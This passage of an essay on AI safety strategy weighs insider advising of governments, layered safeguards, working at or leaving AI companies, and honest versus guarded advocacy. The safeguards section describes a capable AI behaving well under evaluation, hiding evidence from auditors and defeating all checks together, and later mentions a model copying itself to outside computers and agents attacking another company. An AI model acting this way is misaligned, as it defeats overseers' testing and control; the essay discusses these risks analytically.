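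He also says that CeSIA got questions added to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. The framework is a questionnaire about how organisations manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The added questions were about whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a severe risk would be unreasonable unless the company reduced it.

Public documents fit parts of this account. The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has a question about how an organisation defines "unreasonable risks", but none about whistleblower protection or risk thresholds. OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, during France's G7 presidency. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) notes in its guide for prospective participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*,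 that the new version keeps the same seven sections but changes some questions. CeSIA also had access at the right time, as it and the Paris Peace Forum ran a consultation on AI and cybersecurity that spring in support of the French presidency's digital programme. They intended the results for discussions among G7 digital ministries.

None of these documents shows who proposed the new questions. The OECD credits "input from individual experts" and a pilot with organisations from seven countries, and its main stated aim was to make reporting easier for small businesses. Other people had been advising it for years. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* says that experts from government, business, universities and civil society helped design the first version, and Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) says that leading AI developers informed the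 work. Establishing what CeSIA contributed would require comparing the drafts before and after its comments and finding out whether anyone else had asked for the same changes. Only the officials who handled the drafts could do that, and they have little reason to.

Even if CeSIA deserves full credit for the new question, the question's effect is limited. Reporting is voluntary. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation has answered every question and that its links work, but they don't assess the answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list if its answers prove false or it acts against them, but someone would first have to discover this. The OECD published reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft on 2 October 2026, alongside others from the Paris transport operator and a Korean preparatory school.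 A question about whistleblowers does make a participating company put an answer on record, which an employee or journalist can later compare with what the company does. This is a real but small gain, and it doesn't require any company to delay a model.

### The belief that many weak safeguards add up

Small gains matter more to people who think that safeguards add up. Charbel-Raphael calls this defence in depth, and compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the next slice usually covers. Tests before release, incident reports, audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers would each miss some dangers but catch some that the others missed.

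Suppose a dangerous system has a 20% chance of getting past each of three safeguards. If the failures are independent, the chance that it gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, the chance is still 20%, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, but there is a 10% chance that a common cause defeats them all at once, and the remaining failures are independent.

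| How the failures are related | Chance that three safeguards all fail | Chance that four all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| Half from a common cause | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Fully coinciding | 20% | 20% |

When safeguards share the common cause of failure, adding more of this kind cannot bring the risk below 10%. The quality of each safeguard also matters. Three independent safeguards that each fail 95% of the time will all fail together about 86% of the time, so several voluntary questionnaires would offer little protection even if they failed independently.

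A capable AI system could itself cause all the layers to fail together. If it can plan far ahead and recognise when people are testing it, it may behave well during the evaluation, avoid leaving evidence for the auditor and give employees nothing to report. Charbel-Raphael accepts that the argument for layers fails in that case. He thinks rules and institutions are less likely to fail together, because an audit, a release threshold and a liability law tend to fail for different political, technical or legal reasons. He is less confident about technical safeguards such as reading a model's written reasoning and measuring its internal activity, which may miss the same deception. This is a serious weakness, because the rules depend on the technical methods. An auditor who relies on a model's test results will be wrong whenever the tests are, and nobody could enforce a liability law after an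 extinction.

Charbel-Raphael's best reply is that some safeguards produce evidence. Engineers who restrict and monitor a model because it may be hostile might catch it trying to deceive them, and politicians might agree to stronger measures once they had a concrete case. This reply works if an early, clumsy attempt comes before a successful one. He also points out that even a company that knew how to align AI would still need good security and rules about risk, so it would want several layers of safeguards anyway.

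He suspects that this technical question explains much of the disagreement over strategy. An adviser who expects safeguards to fail independently can count each new clause in an official document as progress, and privately helping officials is a good way to get such clauses adopted. MIRI's staff expect that the same abilities would let a superintelligence defeat all the safeguards. They therefore think another reporting rule would barely reduce the risk, and that the only measure worth asking for is one that no official will accept without a large change in public opinion.

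However, people's beliefs about safeguards don't fully determine their strategy. Someone who expects safeguards to fail together could privately advise a president to seek a ban, and someone who trusts layered safeguards could campaign publicly for audits. The case for layers is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal who uses a chatbot to plan an attack may get past its filters and still be caught by a bank or the police, whose work doesn't depend on the filters. It is far harder to believe that safeguards would be independent against a system that can outwit everyone involved.

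### Lost access, hidden mistakes and flattery

An adviser can lose access suddenly. Charbel-Raphael calls dependence on whoever is in office this year a dangerous single point of failure, and says that pressure from legislatures and the public is slower but lasts longer. In France, advisers may lose access even before the next election, because a minister's personal advisers generally leave with the minister, and the National Assembly brought down prime ministers in December 2024 and September 2025. Washington is a larger problem for CeSIA, since Charbel-Raphael expects that much of its strategy will have to wait if the American government refuses to cooperate through 2028. He says people who can get access to the White House should make advising it a priority, but that leaves the strategy just as dependent on a few people's goodwill. A better answer is to use access to secure measures that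 outlast it, such as legislation. The AI Act will still be law after the officials who drafted it have left, whereas Biden's executive order on AI was revoked when he left office.

Private advice also gets less outside criticism than a public campaign, though it needs more. When ControlAI publishes a statement or MIRI publishes a book, critics can find the errors and other campaigners can learn from them. Perhaps only the author and one official will read a private memo that exaggerates what a test can detect, so the author may never learn of the mistake. Where only three or four officials matter, a careless adviser can also make them wary of everyone who raises the subject, and the next adviser won't know why the meeting went badly. Advisers can reduce these risks by consulting people with political experience, as CeSIA says it does, but those people are usually allies and may share the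 advisers' mistakes.

Advisers who solve officials' problems and show them which steps are safe keep getting invited back. This can make advisers timid, because each pleasant meeting gives them more to lose by saying that the minister's policy won't prevent a catastrophe. Charbel-Raphael writes that at some point advisers must say what they really believe or risk becoming sycophants. He doesn't say when that point comes, and there will nearly always be a reason to wait for the next meeting. Advisers could avoid much of this difficulty by explaining their main worry and the reasons for it at the start, then helping with other things as well. Officials would also be less likely to feel misled later.

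Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to the way CeSIA measures success. One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures is how often official documents that will change policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour replies that officials cite only wording they already find acceptable, so a rising count may mean that the government has changed the adviser rather than the reverse. Charbel-Raphael takes this seriously. The UNESCO section partly answers the objection, since the group added a subject it had left out. Officials can fail to act on an idea they find acceptable because nobody has written the paragraph. But a citation count doesn't show whether a paragraph mattered or was merely harmless, and it leaves out the work of pressing an unwelcome proposal that officials take up three years later.

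### Did outside pressure open the doors?

One of Charbel-Raphael's colleagues suggested that insiders could achieve these things only because outsiders had already made officials willing to listen. Charbel-Raphael partly agrees, writing that English-language press coverage that took AI risk seriously made many doors easier to open, though "someone still had to walk through them". He also dropped an earlier draft's claim that the public has no power. Child safety dominates the government's work on AI in several countries, and he thinks this is mostly because voters care about it, not because experts ranked it first.

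CeSIA uses public opinion in its private meetings. It commissioned a poll in which French respondents favoured red lines for AI by nine to one, across party lines, and its staff can cite the result to assure political advisers that supporting red lines is safe. CeSIA also introduced Yoshua Bengio to Hugo Travers, a French YouTuber with a large young audience, and helped prepare an interview that has had more than 600,000 views. By one estimate, this work took less than a day and was CeSIA's most effective public communication in late 2025.

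Charbel-Raphael thinks events have alarmed officials more than any open letter has. He points especially to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability made governments take AI cyberattacks more seriously. If more such shocks are coming, officials will need less persuading that AI is dangerous and more help deciding what to do, which a trusted adviser can provide. But he adds that the officials who now worry about hacking are not yet as worried about biological weapons or loss of control. Someone still has to explain those dangers, and an adviser whom officials value for never causing them trouble is badly placed to do it.

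## The case for influence from inside AI companies

AI companies use their strongest models internally before the public sees them, and officials can't ask about models they don't know exist. An employee will therefore probably be the first to notice if one is misleading its testers. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He left Anthropic in August 2026 to join an outside evaluator because he wants independent people to be able to check whether this has happened. Until they can, this secrecy gives people who fear AI a reason to work at these companies.

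### What an employee can do that an outsider cannot

Outside researchers can query a released model or study one that anyone can download, but employees can examine a model during training and run experiments that need a great deal of computing power. They can also report problems to the people who decide whether to release it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a next-generation model after its own researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI*, an article on the Greek news site Dnews. Few outsiders could have raised those concerns, because the public had never used the model. Managers may have been unusually ready to listen because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, that summer.

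Employees also have some leverage over their employer. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objections from staff work partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing. Companies also fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need. A senior researcher who leaves over safety may take years of knowledge to a competitor, which would hurt the company more than losing a customer's subscription.

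Staff can only object to what they know about, and even a researcher with access to every unreleased model may not know what the company's lobbyists are asking for. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had been quietly showing to people in Washington. The draft would have let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary persuaded one particular court that the risk was imminent, and the order would have lapsed after 45 days. It would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After critics attacked the leaked text online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep pressing, but complained that the company had promoted the bill in a way that made it very hard for insiders to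 object.

An employee can also lose all this access suddenly by being fired. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following the proper procedures, according to *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a report by the Romanian agency Mediafax. The researchers replied that they had acted within their duties and that the firings were terrible for the people who remained. OpenAI says it does not fire people for raising concerns. Wiblin found the company's first explanations weak, and noted that it later alleged a larger breach of trust without saying what it was. Outsiders and most of the researchers' former colleagues can't tell who is right, so those colleagues now have to guess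 how much they can safely say.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers whether staying is worthwhile even at a careless company. Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the harm that untrustworthy AI systems could do. He imagines a company in a great hurry that claims to care about the danger but does little about it, and that employs ten people who take it seriously. They have little political capital, so they must make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their safeguards must take few resources and not slow anyone else down. He thinks ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially, and that having ten is much better than having none.

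Readers of the essay doubted that the ten would get the 3% of the company's computing power that Shlegeris sometimes imagined for them. One reader, drawing on experience at Google, thought 0.3% more likely and said that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. Another recalled that OpenAI had promised its superintelligence team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, and had then taken it back. A promise of resources is therefore weak evidence that insiders have won anything. The ten would also need to be good enough at office politics to get what the company had promised them.

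Employees might matter most in an emergency. Carlsmith, who weighed these arguments before moving to Anthropic, includes "freaking out at the right time and in the right way" among the useful things an AI company could do. If a model tried to copy itself to outside computers, an employee who knew how the company had trained it could advise the chief executive within the hour, while an outsider might spend days learning what had happened. This benefit is hard to measure because the employee mostly waits, and she can always tell herself that the emergency she stayed for has not come yet.

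### Why safety advocates cooperated with the companies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked in 2022 why people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, partly because people worried about AI had started the leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a way to keep AI from harming humanity, and Anthropic's founders were safety researchers who had left OpenAI.

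Alexander's main argument was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that cared about the criticism. If those companies slowed down, or their staff quit, the lead would pass to competitors that cared less, and he named Facebook and Salesforce as the next in line. He asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, dates he said he had made up.

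Whether to pressure a careful AI company depends on whether its care reduces risk more than a delay would. Suppose a careful company building advanced AI in 2040 would face a 30% chance of catastrophe, a careless one would face 50%, and each further year of safety research cut the chance by a tenth. If the careless company built it in 2044 instead, its risk would be 50% × 0.9⁴, or about 33%, so the careful company in 2040 would still be safer. After a five-year delay, the careless company's risk would fall just below 30%, and after thirty years, a possibility that Alexander also raised, it would be about 2%. People who agree that OpenAI is more careful than Facebook can therefore disagree about pressuring OpenAI because they expect different delays.

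Alexander also listed the benefits of cooperation. The companies funded good safety teams and gave them the latest models. AI researchers, whom the safety movement needed to recruit, were neutral or friendly towards it, and might have become hostile if it had attacked their work. Companies were also willing to discuss temporary measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. He called the argument for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

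Alexander wrote this before ChatGPT made a public campaign a realistic alternative, but some of his expectations have held up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist. Alexander had quoted Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, calling warnings about existential risk irresponsible, and Mediafax reports that Zuckerberg now opposes a slowdown. So the companies that grew out of the safety movement seem more willing to discuss restraint, but most of the signatories were still building more capable models.

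Alexander's history also complicates the case for founding another careful company. He speculated that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place so that nobody would have to race. He thought OpenAI, which its founders also justified on safety grounds, had probably started the race.

### Founding a careful company and competing at the frontier

The argument for founding a safety-focused AI company begins with the belief that someone will build advanced AI anyway. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding premise as sincere. The premise is that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so a company that wants to study it has to train or obtain such models, and sales pay for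 the computing power. A successful company can also show its competitors that a safety practice is affordable, and officials have to take its warnings seriously because it knows what it is building.

Carlsmith accepted a version of this argument when he joined Anthropic in 2025. He thought that AI companies were unusually well placed to do some valuable things, such as sharing evidence of dangerous behaviour and supporting the right regulation, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. He judged that these benefits outweighed Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, although he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

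Carlsmith also put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part. In a wiser world, he wrote, nobody would let any company try to build superintelligence with present knowledge. The only justification he found viable was that others would build it regardless. Anthropic's usefulness therefore depends on what its competitors would do without it, which nobody can observe. Carlsmith acknowledged that it also depends on what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which might include campaigning for a ban or making OpenAI's models more capable.

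Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left in August 2026, no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. In Zarkesh's account, the founding premise gradually changed what the company was willing to do. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on AI capabilities at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. People who believe that their company is the most responsible one have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can use that reason to justify almost any compromise that preserves the lead.

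In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, which was not to train any model until it could guarantee that its safeguards would be good enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). He may have been right, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment to stop is only useful if it still applies when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage.

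Zarkesh also thinks the premise makes cooperation harder. If Anthropic races because it distrusts OpenAI, each sign that OpenAI has become more responsible weakens Anthropic's reason for racing. Anthropic's staff therefore have an incentive to keep thinking badly of the people they would have to negotiate a slowdown with. Zarkesh points to OpenAI's recent decision to publish closely guarded measurements of how well its models predict text, which could help the companies agree on a pace. Anthropic might find good technical reasons to reject such a scheme, and might struggle to separate those reasons from its commercial interest.

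Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents on safety and transparency, valuable alignment research and, more recently, some real sacrifices. The company has let external evaluators work inside it, delayed its next large training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These decisions suggest that a company at the frontier can accept some competitive disadvantage. They don't show that Anthropic would accept a crippling one, and Carlsmith was wary of any plan that relied on it doing so.

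### Reasons to leave, or never to join

Pay is the most obvious source of bias. By one estimate, Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year in late 2025, much of it in shares. An employee who persuades the company to drop out of the race may lose most of her wealth. Jacob Coxon avoided this conflict by resigning two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

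Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, and he planned to live in a way that would let him leave comfortably. A reader objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that he had never noticed his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them.

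Employees who plan to give most of their money away may not recognise their shares as a conflict of interest, because they can regard a rising share price as good for the world. Anthropic has matched some employees' gifts of shares to charity, at three to one on up to half their holding for relatively early staff. The Anthropic employee mentioned earlier thought money affected him far less than his social circle and his secure, high-status job did. If he is right, replacing shares with cash would remove only a small part of the bias.

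Zarkesh writes that a bias is hard to see when clever, well-meaning colleagues share it, and that someone who has built an identity around altruism finds it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh had doubts while at Anthropic, but understood the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving and having hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere. Leaving can also bring new friends who share a different set of opinions, so changing one's mind afterwards doesn't prove that the earlier view was wrong. Carlsmith tried to protect himself from such bias by staying in touch with people who disagreed and by publishing many of his main beliefs before he joined, which lets anyone compare them with what he writes now.

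A different objection applies even to an employee with perfect judgement. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that people who plan to do only safety work there misunderstand the companies' priorities. Safety research can speed up a release as well as delay it. If a researcher discovers that a model helps people build weapons, the company has a reason to wait. That reason disappears when a colleague trains the model to refuse. If the training works, the company releases a safer product, but the revenue funds the next, more dangerous model. If the training only hides the problem, the research has made matters worse by speeding up the release of an unsafe model.

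Respected employees may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. A graduate or government minister who sees well-known safety researchers at OpenAI may conclude that the company is managing the risks of AI well. Carlsmith, a philosopher worried about AI, published his criticisms of Anthropic partly so that nobody would mistake his job there for an endorsement. But few employees have an audience for such an explanation, and most people who see that Carlsmith works at Anthropic will never read his.

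In a forum discussion titled *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one participant argued that it is good for some safety researchers to see what is happening inside the leading companies, even if their position is largely ceremonial, though the participant doubted that safety research there is ceremonial. What researchers see only helps the rest of the world if they can eventually tell someone or act on it, so the value of such a job depends heavily on what the employer lets its staff say.

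### Bengio's appeal and the people who stayed

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio argued directly to employees that they should leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work, and begins with his own mistake. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and he told himself that others would solve any problem in time. After ChatGPT, he concluded that the field was much further along than he had assumed.

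Bengio says he doesn't judge people who stay at AI companies. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public to change things for the better. He asks them to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards catastrophe. He thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that America must win the race against China, and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

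Bengio is also recruiting, since he offers researchers who resign a place to keep working on safety. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero has no shareholders, but its staff will have their own reasons to believe that their approach works, and they will have to show that a safe design can keep up with the systems it is meant to replace or guard against.

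Carlsmith had answered much of this a year earlier. He supported a global halt to superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, but thought someone also had to do the safety research that a pause would allow time for. Some of that research needs access to the most capable models. He also thought a company could do a lot to support a pause, for example by giving governments credible evidence of danger. He didn't think a person must leave every organisation that does more harm than good. He knew of people whose own work seemed to him clearly beneficial even though their employer's probably wasn't.

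Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks still worked at Anthropic when they backed Coxon's warning in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Marks said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can nudge them. Their example weakens the claim that only people who leave can be candid, but it is less useful for judging whether staying changes what a company builds. Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

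The effect of resignations depends on who leaves and which company they leave. If only the most worried employees respond to Bengio, the companies may become less careful. Shlegeris's argument suggests that a safety researcher is most valuable at a company with hardly any others. He appears to have written, in a reply under his essay, that the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place. Yet the people most worried about AI prefer to work at Anthropic because they find its attitudes more congenial. Carlsmith admitted that he was adding to this concentration. On this reasoning, Bengio's appeal is strongest for the many safety researchers at the most careful company and weakest for the last few at a careless one, even though those few probably have the best reasons to want to leave.

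If several hundred researchers threatened to resign together unless a company delayed a model, its leaders would have to negotiate, which they wouldn't have to do with an individual. AI company staff have made a threat on that scale once, in November 2023, when OpenAI employees successfully pressed for the return of their chief executive.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal power over an AI company than any employee could have. A non-profit controlled the commercial business, and the non-profit's directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity rather than to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. In November 2023, three of the six directors were insiders: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the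 website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside members dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Their statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. It gave no example and didn't mention any danger from AI. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

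Over the weekend, staff and investors demanded an explanation, but the directors still gave no details. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

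The board could have said more publicly about why it removed Altman. In May 2024 Toner disclosed that he had not told the directors in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and had misled them about the company's safety standards (Fortune, 2024). This was a serious charge, because the directors could hardly oversee safety with false information. Employees could have understood it, but they heard it only six months after Altman had returned.

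The board may have lost its case because it gave no evidence for its accusation against Altman. Most employees liked him, and staff who sympathized with the board had nothing with which to persuade their colleagues. Toner later said that the directors kept their plans secret before the vote because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That doesn't explain why they stayed silent afterward. They may have been following legal advice, or protecting executives who had complained to them in confidence.

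Another reading is that no explanation would have been enough. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Microsoft, which supplied the computing power, could have hired the same people and rebuilt the project outside the directors' control.

People also dispute whether the crisis was about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman's supporters saw inexperienced directors who nearly wrecked a successful company over a personal quarrel. Toner's account fits the finding about trust, but Altman allegedly misled the board about safety, among other things, so the two explanations overlap. The crisis is therefore a poor test of whether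 a board can stop a dangerous model, since the directors never said they were trying to stop one.

The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023 mainly tested formal power. The directors used their authority lawfully, but employees and investors reversed the decision within five days because they didn't understand it and had no reason to accept it. A published explanation might also have failed, but it would have given the directors a chance to win over some of the staff, whose support any decision to slow down would need.

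### The record of departures

People concerned about safety had been leaving AI companies before the crisis, and more left OpenAI afterward. The best-known cases before September 2026 include the following.

| When | Who left | Company | Stated reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2021 | Dario Amodei and several colleagues | OpenAI | Founded Anthropic |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Wanted to speak freely about the risks |
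| February to May 2024 | William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and others | OpenAI | Several had lost confidence in the company; Leike joined Anthropic |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell, Steven Adler | OpenAI | Varied; observers disagree about how far they left in protest |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT |
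| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Warned of several connected global crises |
| August 2026 | Joe Benton, Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Benton wanted independent checks; Zarkesh doubted the company's overall effect |

The statements varied greatly in how much they revealed. Leike, who had co-led the team responsible for controlling superintelligence, made the specific complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril, "not just from AI, or bioweapons" (Hawley, 2026, *A 'World in Peril'*), in a letter that CNN (2026) called cryptic. Sharma also said it was hard at Anthropic to let values govern actions, without identifying which decision had gone wrong.

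A simple count of departures also leaves out why people left and where they went. At least seven safety-focused people left OpenAI between the board crisis and the middle of May 2024, but the company had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Some people counted as losses to safety only changed employers. Leike continued similar work at Anthropic, and an Anthropic safety researcher moved to OpenAI in early 2026.

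People's motives for leaving AI companies are hard to establish, even when they join the discussion themselves. In the comments on Shlegeris's essay, one reader thought that only one or two safety researchers had ever quit a leading company to protest its safety policies. Another counted about six who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee then explained that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving but its safety policies had not, so whether that person left over safety depends on the definition. Someone who appears to be Shlegeris replied that most of the worried people he knew who had left had never directly criticised their old employers. Some had found the work unpleasant, or thought they could do better research elsewhere. Public lists miss many such people, and confidentiality terms may have kept others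 quiet.

Lists of safety departures also leave out everyone who stayed. Ten resignations from a safety team of twelve would be alarming, while ten from a team of several hundred over three years might be ordinary turnover. Few companies publish the figures needed to tell the difference. Comparing totals could also make the most careless company look the best, since a company that never hired safety researchers would have no safety departures.

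Changes within one company are more informative. OpenAI lost several senior safety people in the six months after the board crisis, including both leaders of its superintelligence team, and then broke up the team. In February 2026 CNN cited a report that OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's founding goal. Together these events are good evidence that people who put safety first had lost influence there. They don't show whether the researchers who left would have regained it by staying. They also don't show how many bad decisions the remaining staff have prevented, because companies rarely disclose dangerous plans that employees persuaded them to drop.

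## Whether guarded speech protects credibility or costs it

Suppose an adviser who fears human extinction meets a senator's aide to discuss testing whether AI models can help make biological weapons. If she mentions extinction and then spends the hour on weapons, she is choosing her emphasis. If she never mentions it, she is withholding her main reason, and the aide will probably assume that weapons worry her most. If the aide asks whether AI could wipe out humanity and she says she has never given it much thought, she is deceiving him. Defenders of guarded speech usually have emphasis in mind, while its critics are often thinking of deceit.

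Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Olivia Jimenez, who had moved to Washington, tried to work out how guarded advocates can be without misleading people in a published conversation, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023). Jimenez found that it took a long time to explain how an AI takeover related to the policy she was recommending. She was often tempted to mention extinction briefly and then discuss whichever true concern was most closely related to the policy. She wouldn't call that lying, but she thought it gave officials the wrong idea of what mattered most. She also worried that people who talk calmly about balancing innovation and safety don't sound as if they think everyone might die.

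Habryka sympathised with people who found the full explanation too long for a meeting, but he objected to people who asked their friends to hide what they believed and whom they knew. Jimenez said a few people in AI governance had asked her to play down their friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other. Such a request goes beyond withholding information and involves a second person in deceit.

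Listeners can't always tell whether a speaker is being guarded or is really unsure. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked about apocalyptic risks from AI. Two witnesses played them down, and Jason Matheny, who heads the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, said he didn't know. Readers could only guess at what Matheny believed. Habryka thought he was obscuring his real beliefs. Another reader, who had watched the recording, pointed out that Peters ended by asking how fast AI was moving, so Matheny may only have been unsure about the timing.

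### The charge of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, then both at the AI company Conjecture, argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the speaker intends. They had met many people who privately thought progress towards AGI should stop, but who considered a halt infeasible and publicly argued only for what seemed achievable.

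Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Safety researchers endorsed these policies loudly but kept quiet about wanting a halt, so people kept telling Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority even among those who feared AI. This argument is strong whether or not the silence counts as lying. If a hundred researchers privately favour a halt but most wait for others to say so first, officials will hear it from only a handful. Silence may protect each researcher's reputation while making the view they share look extreme.

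But the argument applies only to people who hold the belief. Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher associated with the scaling policies. He replied that he had never hidden his views and often said risk would be lower if everyone built AI later and more slowly, but he thought that coordinating such a slowdown would be costly and would need clearer evidence of danger. Another reader doubted that most of the accused wanted an immediate halt, since some thought well-enforced scaling policies could bring the risk below 10%. One of Christiano's colleagues added that accusing people of bad faith makes it nearly impossible to discuss whether they are right.

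Alfour answered some of the critics in *On Lies and Liars*, where he defined a lie as communication that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. On this definition people can lie by omission or even by accident, and he accepted that some lies are justified, such as misleading a murderer who asks where a friend is. Research by Huppert and Levine, as described by Chicago Booth, similarly defines dishonesty as fostering false beliefs in others, which can include dodging a question. Still, the broad definition hides a difference that matters to an official, who can protect himself by asking questions if his adviser would answer them honestly.

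The campaigners for candour were not always open themselves. In October 2023 ControlAI campaigned against responsible scaling policies, using a truck with a video screen in London and a website that at first didn't say who was behind it. The site later named Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as the director. Habryka recalled that Conjecture had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would damage relations with the company. Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard a somewhat different account from its staff.

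### Soares on courage

Nate Soares argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (MIRI, 2025) that withholding concerns about AI fails even as a tactic. He writes that listeners take their cues from the speaker, so if she seems ashamed of thinking that AI could kill everyone, they treat the idea as shameful. He adds that she doesn't need to sound like a crank, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have said similar things.

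He also argues that someone who believed a technology was about to kill everyone would not normally respond by asking its makers for an annual report. A politician who hears a grave warning followed by a mild request may suspect that the speaker doesn't believe the warning or wants something else, such as rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

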